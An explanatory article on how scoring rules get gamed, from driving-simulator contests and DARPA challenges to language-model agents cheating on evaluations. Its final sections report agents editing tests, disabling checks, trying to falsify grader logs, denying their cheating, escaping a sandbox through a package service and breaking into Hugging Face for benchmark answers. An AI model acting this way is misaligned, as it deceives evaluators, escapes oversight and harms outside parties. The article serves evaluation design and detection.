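Yes, and two of the leading entrants in the CARLA Leaderboard did so deliberately in 2024. This public contest ranks self-driving programs by how they drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator. On the contest's practice routes, one team's program scored 0.96 out of 100 when it drove as far as it could, and 5.10 when it stopped after about a kilometre.

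### Completion multiplied by penalties

In version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard contest, a route's score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below 1 for each infraction. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80 percent of the route, hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 38.4.

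This is the multiplier form of a safety rule, and it causes trouble on long routes. Suppose a program commits λ infractions per kilometre, each with the factor p, on a route of L kilometres. If it stops after x kilometres, its score is roughly:

score = 100 × (x / L) × p^(λx)

The distance term grows steadily, while the penalty term shrinks by the same percentage every kilometre. If the car hits another vehicle every two kilometres (λ = 0.5, p = 0.6), each kilometre removes about 23 percent of its score. The second kilometre is still worth driving because it doubles the distance covered. The eleventh adds only a tenth to the distance, so it lowers the score. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop:

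x = 1 / (λ ln(1/p))

Here the car scores highest by stopping after 3.9 km. On a 12 km route, a car that stops there scores about 12, and one that finishes scores about 5. The best stopping distance doesn't depend on the route length L, so a car maximizing its score would leave more of a longer route undriven.

The formula assumes that infractions occur at an even pace. If they occur at random, lucky runs raise the average score, and the best stopping point moves to 5 km. A system that stops there scores about 15, compared with 9 for finishing the route, so it still scores higher by stopping early.

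Stopping also carried no penalty. If a car stood still for 180 seconds, the harness ended the route and moved on to the next one. The harness did penalize driving too slowly, but only when the car completed a quarter of the route, so a car that stopped before completing the first quarter never incurred that penalty.

### Choosing where to stop

*CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the program that won the contest's 2024 track for cars without a detailed map. The team had noticed that stopping early could maximise the score, and they tried several distances on the official test server, whose routes are secret. The program scored 3.93 when it stopped after 1,300 metres, 4.49 after 1,800 metres, 6.87 after 2,100 metres and 6.35 after 2,400 metres. The runner-up scored 5.18, so changing the stopping distance could change the score by more than the gap between first and second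 place.

Some of this was luck, because when Renz and colleagues submitted the program three times at each of the two longer distances, the averages were almost the same, 5.87 and 5.8. They also had the car stop only once its steering was nearly straight, because other vehicles might hit it if it stopped in the middle of a junction.

Six months later, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* when stopping early raises a program's score. On practice routes of about 10.3 km, it does so if infractions remove more than about 9 percent of the score per kilometre. Their own program, the runner-up, lost 57 percent per kilometre, which put its best stopping point at 1.18 km. With early stopping, it completed an average of 11 percent of the route instead of 69 percent, but its average penalty factor rose from 0.04 to 0.43 and its score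 rose from 0.96 to 5.10.

A system that drives well enough gains nothing by stopping early. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the simulator's internal data instead of camera images, lost roughly 8 percent per kilometre by the same calculation. It completed 92 percent of the practice routes and scored 40.20.

Zimmerlin and colleagues note that no good entry on the official server had completed more than 18.1 percent of the routes, and infer that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. This inference goes further than the evidence, because a program that drives badly can also have a low completion rate. For example, UniAD, an older program that they ran without a stopping rule, completed 1.4 percent of the practice routes.

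### Two repairs

The organisers agreed that there was a problem. On the CARLA Leaderboard site, they wrote that entrants were now looking for the best moment to stop, which went "against the spirit of the leaderboard". Version 2.1, introduced in March 2025, kept the routes but changed the penalty factor:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

Here n is the number of infractions of each kind and c is the coefficient for that kind. The table uses the coefficients in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

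| Infraction | Version 2.0 factor | Version 2.1 coefficient | Version 2.1 factor after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The first infraction has about the same effect as before, but later ones matter much less. Five collisions with vehicles used to reduce the score to 8 percent of its starting value, and now reduce it to 22 percent.

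Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair, which bases the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of their total number. A car that keeps driving equally badly then keeps the same penalty factor, and its score rises in proportion to distance. Here are the three rules applied to the earlier example, with a collision every two kilometres on a 12 km route:

| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Penalty on the rate |
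|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 3.9 km | 12.0 | 13.7 | 25.2 |
| 6 km | 10.8 | 16.1 | 38.7 |
| 12 km | 4.7 | 19.2 | 77.5 |

Both repairs make finishing the best choice for a car that must decide in advance how far to drive. But under version 2.1, a car that counts its own infractions can still gain by stopping early. Suppose the same car, by luck, covers the first 6 km without a collision. If it stops there, it scores 50. If it drives on, it can expect three collisions, and its average score at the finish is about 38. The organisers wrote that early stopping would no longer be valid, which is too strong if a program can detect its own collisions. With a penalty on the rate, the lucky car would average about 88 by finishing, so it should keep going.

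Basing the penalty on the infraction rate also makes bad driving look better. For example, a car that hits six vehicles in 12 km scores 77.5. Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest harsher penalty factors to bring the scores back down.

### Comfortable while stuck

Bench2Drive, another benchmark that uses CARLA, has 220 routes of only about 150 metres each, so a system gains little by stopping early. But Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score, and until recently standing still was the easiest way to raise it.

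The comfort score divides a drive into one-second segments and counts the share in which acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits based on human driving. A stationary car stays within those limits in every segment. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight programs, which showed a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and the share of time spent stationary. The two programs with the highest comfort scores, UniAD and VAD, stood still for almost half the time and had the two lowest driving scores.

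Part of this came from errors in the harness code, which was written for ten measurements per second when CARLA records twenty. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates look 57 times too high. Moving cars therefore failed almost every segment. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the code, the correlation fell only to 0.66. The rest came from a loophole in the scoring, which counted the seconds a car spent stuck as comfortable. They closed it by dividing each route into 100 equal stretches of road instead of seconds, so that a car earns nothing while it waits. The correlation then fell to 0.06.

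The faulty score also made it look as if programs had to drive harshly to do well. In the original results, driving score and comfort had a correlation of −0.73. There was no detectable trade-off with the corrected measure after allowing for speed, although eight programs are too few to rule out a weak one.

### Replayed drives and closed-loop tests

CARLA and Bench2Drive are closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what it sees next. If it drifts towards the kerb, the next camera image shows the kerb closer. Many driving benchmarks instead use open-loop tests, which replay recordings of human drives. The driving system proposes a path at each recorded moment, and the scorer measures how far that path is from the one the human took. The car never follows the proposed path, so the proposal doesn't affect the next image.

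A program can do well on such a test without looking at the road. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recall that a small neural network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best programs on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings. Human drivers mostly carry on as before, and nuScenes contains a lot of straight driving, so predicting that the car will continue its present motion is usually accurate. Zimmerlin and colleagues report that AD-MLP, a program that also relies on the car's own motion, scored 18 out of 100 in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive and completed none of the routes without an infraction.

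Distance from the human's path is also a poor measure for programs that do use cameras. Across seven programs, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between this distance and closed-loop driving score. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives. For example, a program loses points if it passes a parked van slightly wider than the human did.

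A closed-loop test can also hide a program's mistakes if the harness does some of the steering. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaced a program's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios, it did this in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off on a subset of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. With the original controller, a dummy program that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant 5 metres per second scored 49.

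### Gates and averages

Closed-loop tests take a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for something in between. *NAVSIM* (2024) takes one recorded moment, asks the program for a four-second plan and simulates the car following it, while everyone else on the road moves as they did in the recording. It then checks the plan for collisions and other problems instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. Wang and colleagues give the formula:

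score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC and DAC act as gates, so no amount of progress can make up for a zero in either. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). According to *MORE* (2026), progress is relative to a safe upper bound, which a reference planner estimates.

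nuPlan, an older benchmark of recorded driving that also has a closed-loop mode, likewise multiplies gates by a weighted average. Its comfort check is all-or-nothing, so one jolt in a single frame fails the whole drive.

Under NAVSIM's formula, a car that stands at a clear junction and plans to stay there can pass everything except progress and get 7/12 of the points, or 58 percent. That is a high score for a stationary car, but reckless plans can also score highly. A plan that makes full progress with a 40 percent chance of hitting another vehicle, and is otherwise perfect, averages 60 percent.

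*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents NAVSIM's second version, which adds gates for traffic lights and driving direction, and measures of lane keeping and further aspects of comfort. Progress now has a weight of 5 out of a total of 16, so the waiting car gets 69 percent in a single stage. A violation also doesn't count if the human driver committed it in the same scene. This excuses crossing the centre line to get round an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide real failures.

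The second version also tests whether a program can recover from small errors. After the program makes its first plan, the harness shows it several artificial camera views from points near where the human driver was four seconds later. The views closest to where the program's own plan ended count most. The harness then multiplies the results of the two stages. The other vehicles now react to the car, but pedestrians still don't.

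Cautious driving scores well on this leaderboard. In March 2026, an entry called SimScale scored 53.2 with first-stage progress of 70 percent, while LTFv6 scored 31.9 with 84 percent. SimScale also stayed on the drivable area in 99 percent of first-stage scenes, against 87 percent for LTFv6, so its higher score doesn't show that it exploited a loophole. But readers can't tell from the total alone how much of its lead came from safer driving and how much progress it gave up.

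### Do good scores predict safe driving?

Cao and colleagues compared their score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. A straight-line fit explained 80 percent of the variation, compared with 70 percent for the best single-stage test. This is useful for anyone who wants a substitute for nuPlan that needs less computation, but both scores contain similar checks for collisions, progress and comfort, which probably accounts for some of the agreement. Cao and colleagues don't claim any correlation with the performance of real vehicles.

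Wang and colleagues made a harder comparison, between the first NAVSIM score and the driving score on Bench2Drive. Across eight programs, the rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 for the full NAVSIM score, 0.83 for progress alone, and only 0.45 for the collision measure. One reason for the low figure is that all eight programs scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so the measure barely distinguished them. The driving score also includes route completion, so a measure that predicts it well may be predicting which programs finish the route.

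The main exception was SafeDrive, which came first on all three of NAVSIM's safety measures but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues say it ranked lower on Bench2Drive because it drove too cautiously and was penalized for being slow. This explanation is doubtful because, by their account, the version of Bench2Drive's rules used for the comparison reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Their data also show that SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two programs that beat it on Bench2Drive.

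*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a driving score can favour progress over safety. Removing the part of a planner that encourages progress cut collisions from 10 to 2 across 36 simulated routes, and collisions per kilometre fell by three quarters. But the car completed less of each route, and its driving score dropped from 63.6 to 53.1. Choosing between the two versions by driving score would therefore have meant picking the one with five times as many collisions. Whether driving less raises the score depends on the scoring rule and the length of the route, and in either case the car with the higher score may not be the safer one.

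*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of what a high NAVSIM score leaves out. It used 269 ordinary junction turns from three closed-loop simulators with realistic images. Four programs that scored 88.6 to 91.7 on NAVSIM's extended score, close to the human drivers' 94.5, completed only 9 to 68 percent of the turns, depending on the program and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent. On NAVSIM's own turns, the same programs had succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time under a stricter rule.

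Those high scores also need to be read with care, because one of the four programs, DrivoR, has an extended score of 90.1 in this comparison but 54.5 on NAVSIM's official leaderboard of hard scenes. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting the extended score on the first version's scenes without the second stage.

In the failed turns, cars most often left the road or hit something beside it. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles that the car had caused. To find out why the turns failed, Gao and colleagues tested three programs on turns the programs normally completed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Between a fifth and a third of the turns failed when the rotation was towards the program's weaker side, but the programs always corrected a rotation the other way. When the researchers adjusted the plans in failed turns to correct the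 car's heading, about half of those turns succeeded.

NAVSIM can easily miss an error like this because its first stage starts every plan from a position that a human driver reached, and its second stage starts close to one. In a closed-loop test, the car has to continue from the position it was in after its last mistake.

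## How do contest organisers keep entrants from playing to the rules?

The teams that stopped their cars early in the CARLA contest broke no rules. They had worked out from the scoring formula how to win. Organisers should expect skilled people competing for a prize to do this, so they need rules under which honest work scores higher than tricks.

DARPA has tried several approaches in its contests for autonomous systems. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) of 2016, machines attacked and defended software without human help. In the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, robots searched tunnels and caves for objects. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ended in 2025, programs found and repaired flaws in open-source software.

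### Leaving a flaw unpatched

The seven machines in the CGC final all ran the same network services, which contained planted flaws. A machine could replace a service with a patched version, and it could attack the same service on its rivals' machines. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring rule they designed. For each service in each round, it was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

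Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if the service failed functional tests or used over 5 percent more time or memory than the original. Without this term, a machine could have earned the full security score by replacing a service with a program that did nothing. Security was 1 if any rival attacked the service successfully and 2 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals that the machine itself had attacked successfully. A machine that left a service unchanged and attacked no rivals therefore earned 2 points for it, or 1 if a rival broke in.

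Installing a patch also set a service's availability to zero for one round, while rivals examined the new version. The organisers wanted to discourage constant patching and to imitate the effects of real downtime. In the round-by-round data that fuzyll (2016) extracted from DARPA's files in *the only winning move*, a service stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. Over 17 rounds, an unpatched service earns 34 points, minus one for each round in which an attack succeeds. If a patch installed at the start stops every attack, the service earns nothing in the first round and twice its availability in each of the other 16.

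| Availability after the patch | Points over 17 rounds | Rounds of successful attack needed for the patch to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 25.6 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 19.2 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 16 | Never |

In the last row, the patched service scores less than an unpatched one that rivals break into every round. Brumley (2018), who led the winning team, confirms in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that when a patch added more than 5 percent overhead, running the buggy original could be better.

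Waiting for a successful attack before patching usually made sense. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services, so teams that patched early usually gave up a round's points without preventing a break-in. Price and colleagues conclude that patching in response to attacks would have scored higher than the strategies teams used.

fuzyll calculated that a machine that did nothing at all would have scored 258,500 points and come third, which was worth $750,000. Five of the seven finalists scored less. The winner, Mayhem, stopped doing anything useful for roughly the last 30 rounds and still finished first with 270,042. The figure for the idle machine may be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched services might have worked against an unpatched one. fuzyll blames the difficulty of the problem rather than the design of the game. But the design also mattered, because the final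 tested security only with attacks that rivals had managed to build.

The qualifying round had been stricter. The organisers ran their own attacks, and a machine that stopped none of them scored zero for that program. Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), by the team that came third in the final, describes a loophole in that round too. An attack counted only if the program crashed, so at least one team that qualified replaced the crashing instruction with a command to exit. The team got its defence points even though an attack still stopped the program from working.

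In the final, teams found ways around the performance limits as well. Many of the services were so small that one extra page of memory could ruin their availability. The organisers had therefore padded them with a useless document and a calculation that ran over it. Teams stripped out the padding and used the room for general-purpose defences, which the limits were meant to discourage. One team's attacks ended in an infinite loop, which could slow down everything else on the rival's machine. Failed attacks carried no penalty, so a few teams launched generic attacks when they had no working one. One of these teams guessed at a secret value and was right once.

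### Forty-five reports for forty objects

Guessing without penalty would have been a much bigger problem in the Subterranean Challenge. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) gave a team one point for correctly reporting an object's type, such as a backpack or a survivor, and its position to within 5 metres. The team learned within about a second whether the report was right. In the deciding round for physical robots, the course held 40 objects and each team could submit up to 45 reports. DARPA said it set this cap to discourage false reports.

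Suppose the course fits in a box 200 metres long, 100 metres wide and 10 metres high. A cube with sides of about 5.8 metres fits inside a sphere with a radius of 5 metres, so a report giving the cube's centre as the location is within 5 metres of any object in the cube. Filling the box takes 1,260 cubes, so with ten types of object, a program could try every type in every cube with 12,600 reports. At four reports a second, it would finish in under an hour and score all 40 points without a robot leaving the starting gate.

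With 45 reports, the same blind guessing earns less than half a point on average. DARPA also planned further checks and warned that it might reject reports from places a team's robots had never explored.

The cap still allows better-informed guesses. Two teams tied for the lead in the final with 23 points each, and a team with 23 correct reports can make up to 22 wrong ones. If a robot has seen a backpack but its position estimate could be 10 metres out, the team can report several positions until one scores. Wrong reports don't hurt the team unless it later runs out of reports.

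DARPA could have deducted a point for each wrong report instead of capping the number of reports, but then a team would gain by reporting an object only if it was more than 50 percent sure. A robot that was 40 percent sure it had found a survivor would score better by not reporting it, even though a rescue robot should report possible survivors. The cap lets teams report doubtful sightings, at least until they run short of reports.

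### The price of a wrong answer in AIxCC

Finalists in AIxCC earned points for "proofs of vulnerability", which are inputs that trigger a flaw, and for patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025) set the maximum at 2 points for a proof, 6 for a patch and 1 for judging correctly whether somebody else's bug report was true. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. There was also a bonus for "bundles", which linked the submissions that concerned the same flaw. The score for each challenge was:

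challenge score = (1 − (1 − r)⁴) × (proofs + patches + judgements + bundles)

Here r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A program with 90 percent accuracy kept nearly all its points. At 50 percent accuracy it kept 94 percent of its points, at 25 percent it kept 68 percent, and at 10 percent it kept 34 percent.

Under this curve, the first few mistakes barely lower the score. Suppose a program has made ten correct submissions on a challenge, worth 40 points in all, and has a doubtful patch worth 4.5. If it has made no mistakes so far, a wrong patch lowers its score by less than a hundredth of a point, so the patch is worth submitting even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. After ten mistakes, a wrong patch lowers the score by about half a point, so the patch needs roughly a one-in-ten chance of being right to be worth submitting.

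Mistakes in bundles were penalised much more heavily. A correct bundle could add up to 7 points and an incorrect one deducted as much as it would have added, so a bundle was worth submitting only if it was more likely right than wrong. The teams evidently took this seriously, as 91 of the 99 bundles were correct according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by organisers and entrants. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles contained a patch that didn't work, and the other linked the wrong submissions.

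The accuracy multiplier affected the final ranking. Theori had 227.0 points before penalties and Trail of Bits had 220.0, but Theori lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished third. Trail of Bits (2025) reported an overall accuracy above 90 percent and lost only 0.6 points.

Still, the penalty was mild. The multiplier reduced Theori's score by about 7 percent and Fuzzing Brain's by about 8 percent, although only 32 percent and 23 percent of their patches were accurate. DARPA applied it to each challenge separately, and both teams made most of their mistakes in bursts on a few challenges, so their scores on the others were largely unaffected. Shellphish, whose patches were all accurate, had the smallest penalty but came fifth. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running for the full 143 hours. Team Atlanta's system did, and the team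 won with 392.8 points.

### How the finalists responded

All seven finalists submitted proofs as soon as they had them, because speed earned points. Duplicate proofs didn't count as inaccurate, so Lacrosse's program lost little by sending more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

Surplus patches counted as inaccurate, so teams limited or delayed them. Four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover all the flaws they had proved. The other three wrote patches even for flaws they couldn't prove, but held those patches back. Theori waited at least 45 minutes, Fuzzing Brain until half the time had gone, and Lacrosse until the last half hour. Waiting reduced a patch's value, which had fallen by a quarter at the halfway point.

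Some of this caution kept teams from earning points. The organisers asked the programs to judge 13 bug reports, five of which were false. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain never called a report false, so they could earn nothing from those five. The team 42-b3yond-6ug judged all 13, got ten right and earned more from this task than anyone else.

DARPA required each patch to build successfully, pass the software's functional tests and stop every known proof of the flaw, including those from rival teams. Trail of Bits pointed out in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that teams could use proofs to defeat their rivals' patches and lower those rivals' accuracy. This gave each team a reason to find weaknesses in the others' work, but a poor patch could still score well if the other teams had found few proofs.

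Bad patches can pass even these checks. Zhang and colleagues ran two general-purpose patching programs on the contest's 63 planted flaws, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches from one program and 26 of the 57 from the other. Some patches cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without correcting its cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but got the colours wrong at the edges.

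### Hiding the formula

The AICA Challenge, a contest hosted by Masaryk University's computer security team in the Czech Republic, keeps part of its scoring secret. Entrants write agents that attack simulated computer networks. The contest's *Evaluation methodology* describes the evaluation as "essentially a black box", with limits and delays on submissions. These measures are meant to stop agents from optimising for the reward formula. Entrants know that correct steps towards the goal earn points, and that repeated actions, failed exploits, detection and unnecessary messages lose them, but they don't know how many points each one earns or loses.

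The organisers admit that entrants can infer some of this, and suggest comparing the sample agent's results in two scenarios. With unlimited submissions, it wouldn't stay secret for long. If a score were a simple sum with seven unknown weights, an entrant who counted each agent's actions could work out the weights from seven suitably different runs. The real formula is more complicated, but the limit on submissions probably does more than secrecy to stop entrants working it out.

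CGC's organisers also published the general formula without saying exactly how they would measure performance. Teams had to submit trial programs and see how they scored. Price and colleagues say this was partly to prevent gaming, but that it caused too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the measurements incorrectly. The Phrack article reports a discrepancy of about 10 percent between the team's own measurements and the organisers', in a contest that allowed only 5 percent overhead. Most teams also avoided network filters, a legitimate defence, and some later explained that they couldn't predict how much the filters would lower their scores. The secrecy didn't stop teams from stripping the padding, because the trial runs let them find out that they could.

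### What each device blocks

| Device | Shortcut it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on reports | Guessing everywhere | Teams that run short leave out doubtful but useful sightings |
| Accuracy multiplier | Flooding the scorer with wrong answers | The first wrong answers are almost free |
| Points off for wrong bundles | Guessing at links between findings | Programs say nothing unless they are fairly sure |
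| Functionality tests | Securing a program by disabling it | Somebody has to write the tests, and patches can break whatever they miss |
| Attacks from rivals | Patches that stop only one known attack | The score depends on who else enters |
| Secret weights, few submissions | Tuning an agent to the formula | Entrants misjudge what matters, and outsiders can't check the rule |
| Judges' discretion | Tricks that nobody foresaw | Entrants can't be sure what is allowed |

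Publishing the scoring rules early gives people who want to win a reason to look for faults while organisers can still fix them. DARPA released its draft scoring for the AIxCC semifinal in December 2023 and revised it in March 2024 after public feedback, according to the *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024). Trail of Bits, a future finalist, commented on the draft in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024). The semifinal revealed another fault: teams got credit for a patch only if they had also proved the flaw, which put programs that were good at repair but poor at discovery at a disadvantage. DARPA dropped this condition for the final and held three unscored rounds before it. DARPA still releases drafts early, and its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), for a medical triage contest, promises one at least nine months before each event.

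A secret rule gets none of this scrutiny, so its mistakes can go uncorrected until after the prizes are awarded. Secrecy makes a loophole harder to calculate in advance, but entrants can still find one by experiment. Although CarLLaVA's developers had CARLA's formula, they chose their stopping distance by trying several on the official server. They could have done the same without the formula, but a strict limit on submissions would have made it harder.

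The better compromise is to publish the formula and hide the test cases, as the Subterranean Challenge did with the positions of its objects and AIxCC did with its planted flaws. Entrants then know what earns points but can't prepare the answers. However, this protects only against memorising. CARLA's official routes were also secret, but entrants could still raise their scores by stopping early because the fault was in the formula.

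Organisers rely on judges to handle tricks that get past every other safeguard. The Subterranean Challenge had a Chief Judge whose decisions were final. CGC ruled out expert judgement because there were too many submissions to score by hand. DARPA's AIxCC guide acknowledged that its organisers "cannot rule out loopholes", and said that exploiting the scoring without addressing vulnerabilities was against the spirit of the contest. Its example of a bad patch was one that fixes a memory error by removing every command that frees memory. It also invited teams to ask beforehand if they were unsure about a strategy. The threat of disqualification can deter people, who know what the organisers meant, but it has no effect on a program trained only to raise its score. Even language-model agents, which can read such a rule, have sometimes tampered with their graders.

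## Do language-model agents game their test harnesses?

Language-model agents game their test harnesses often enough that testers now have to check for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught every model in a 2026 study trying to cheat on its hacking tests. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems to get the answers.

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose its actions, and can usually read files, run commands and write code until it considers its task finished. The agents in combat simulators found their shortcuts by trial and error, and most could act only on the simulated world. A language-model agent can also act on the test harness. Within a single run, it can open the file that contains its tests, work out how the grader will judge its answer and look for an easier way to pass. An agent told to make a failing test pass can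 repair the program, but it can also edit the test if the test file is on the same machine.

### What the US standards institute found in its logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for NIST, the US standards institute. In late 2025 it searched its old test records for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. By this definition, an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it is doing anything wrong.

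They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
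| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws), internal version | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

The rates behind the averages vary widely between models. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench tasks and detected five cases of code written to suit the tests. All five came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which gives that model a rate of 1 percent. In one case, o4-mini had to fix a program that stopped whenever a built-in check failed, and it turned off the check.

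CVE-Bench had the most cheating because its grader checked only the result. In some tasks, the agent had to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it did, and the grader recorded a success. The same flood could take down a real server, so this is a scoring loophole. Access to the online walkthroughs is a harness fault, because the testers had left the answers accessible.

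Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right. Several edited the SWE-bench test files, which had no effect because the harness restores the files before grading. These attempts don't distort the scores, but they show that a low rate of successful cheating can be due more to the harness than to the model.

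### Closing the gaps

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing whatever gives away the answer, fixing bugs that allow unintended solutions, and keeping agents from editing files used in scoring. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its hacking tests, it lets agents install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites, since a human expert would also consult documentation.

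It also suggests checks that the agent can't see. Suppose the visible test for a squaring function checks that an input of 3 gives 9. An agent can pass by writing code that always returns 9, but a hidden test with an input of 4 will catch it.

CAISI found faults in its own instructions too. The old CVE-Bench prompt limited the agent to the information it had been given. This ruled out downloading the target's source code, which CAISI considers legitimate, but the rules did not require the agent to use the specified flaw. The new prompt allows the download, forbids looking up exploits, and states that crashing the server without using the specified flaw will count as a failure. Clear rules make the comparison between models fairer only if testers enforce them, because otherwise a model that obeys scores lower than one that doesn't.

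To enforce rules against cheating, someone has to read the transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read them first, using a list of known tricks and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases that had an average rating of at least 5 and were confirmed by human reviewers. Its figures are lower bounds because the reviewers can still miss a trick.

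AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better as evidence, because many cheated without discussing it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, one of the five models. That rate includes failed attempts, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's rates, which count only successes. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers had trained them. But CAISI's *Background* cites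 a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The tasks in that study were impossible to solve honestly, which may explain why its result differs from AISI's.

### Answers from another company's servers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service.

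OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might hold the benchmark's solutions. They then broke into its production systems and obtained solutions from its database. OpenAI concluded that the agents were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

The agents got out through the one connection they legitimately needed. CAISI's policy for hacking tests also allows package installation. Limiting agents to a few permitted connections isn't enough if the software behind those connections has flaws.

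OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over the package service, so they took the service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, by which time Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and announced it.

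The choice of tasks played a large part in the agents' behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the package service, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from those 198, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the rest. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to join in. A program with a fixed list of manoeuvres would have failed these tasks, but OpenAI had trained its agents to persist, and they had plenty of time to look for another way.

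Training had also rewarded similar tricks. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by comparing outputs. It instead got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the research model. Some agents also tried to erase or falsify records to fool the automatic grader, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed altered the logs its graders used.

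OpenAI calls the incident an outlier. It later built a test to measure how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the attack rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT product. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means results from one set-up can be a very poor guide to behaviour in another.

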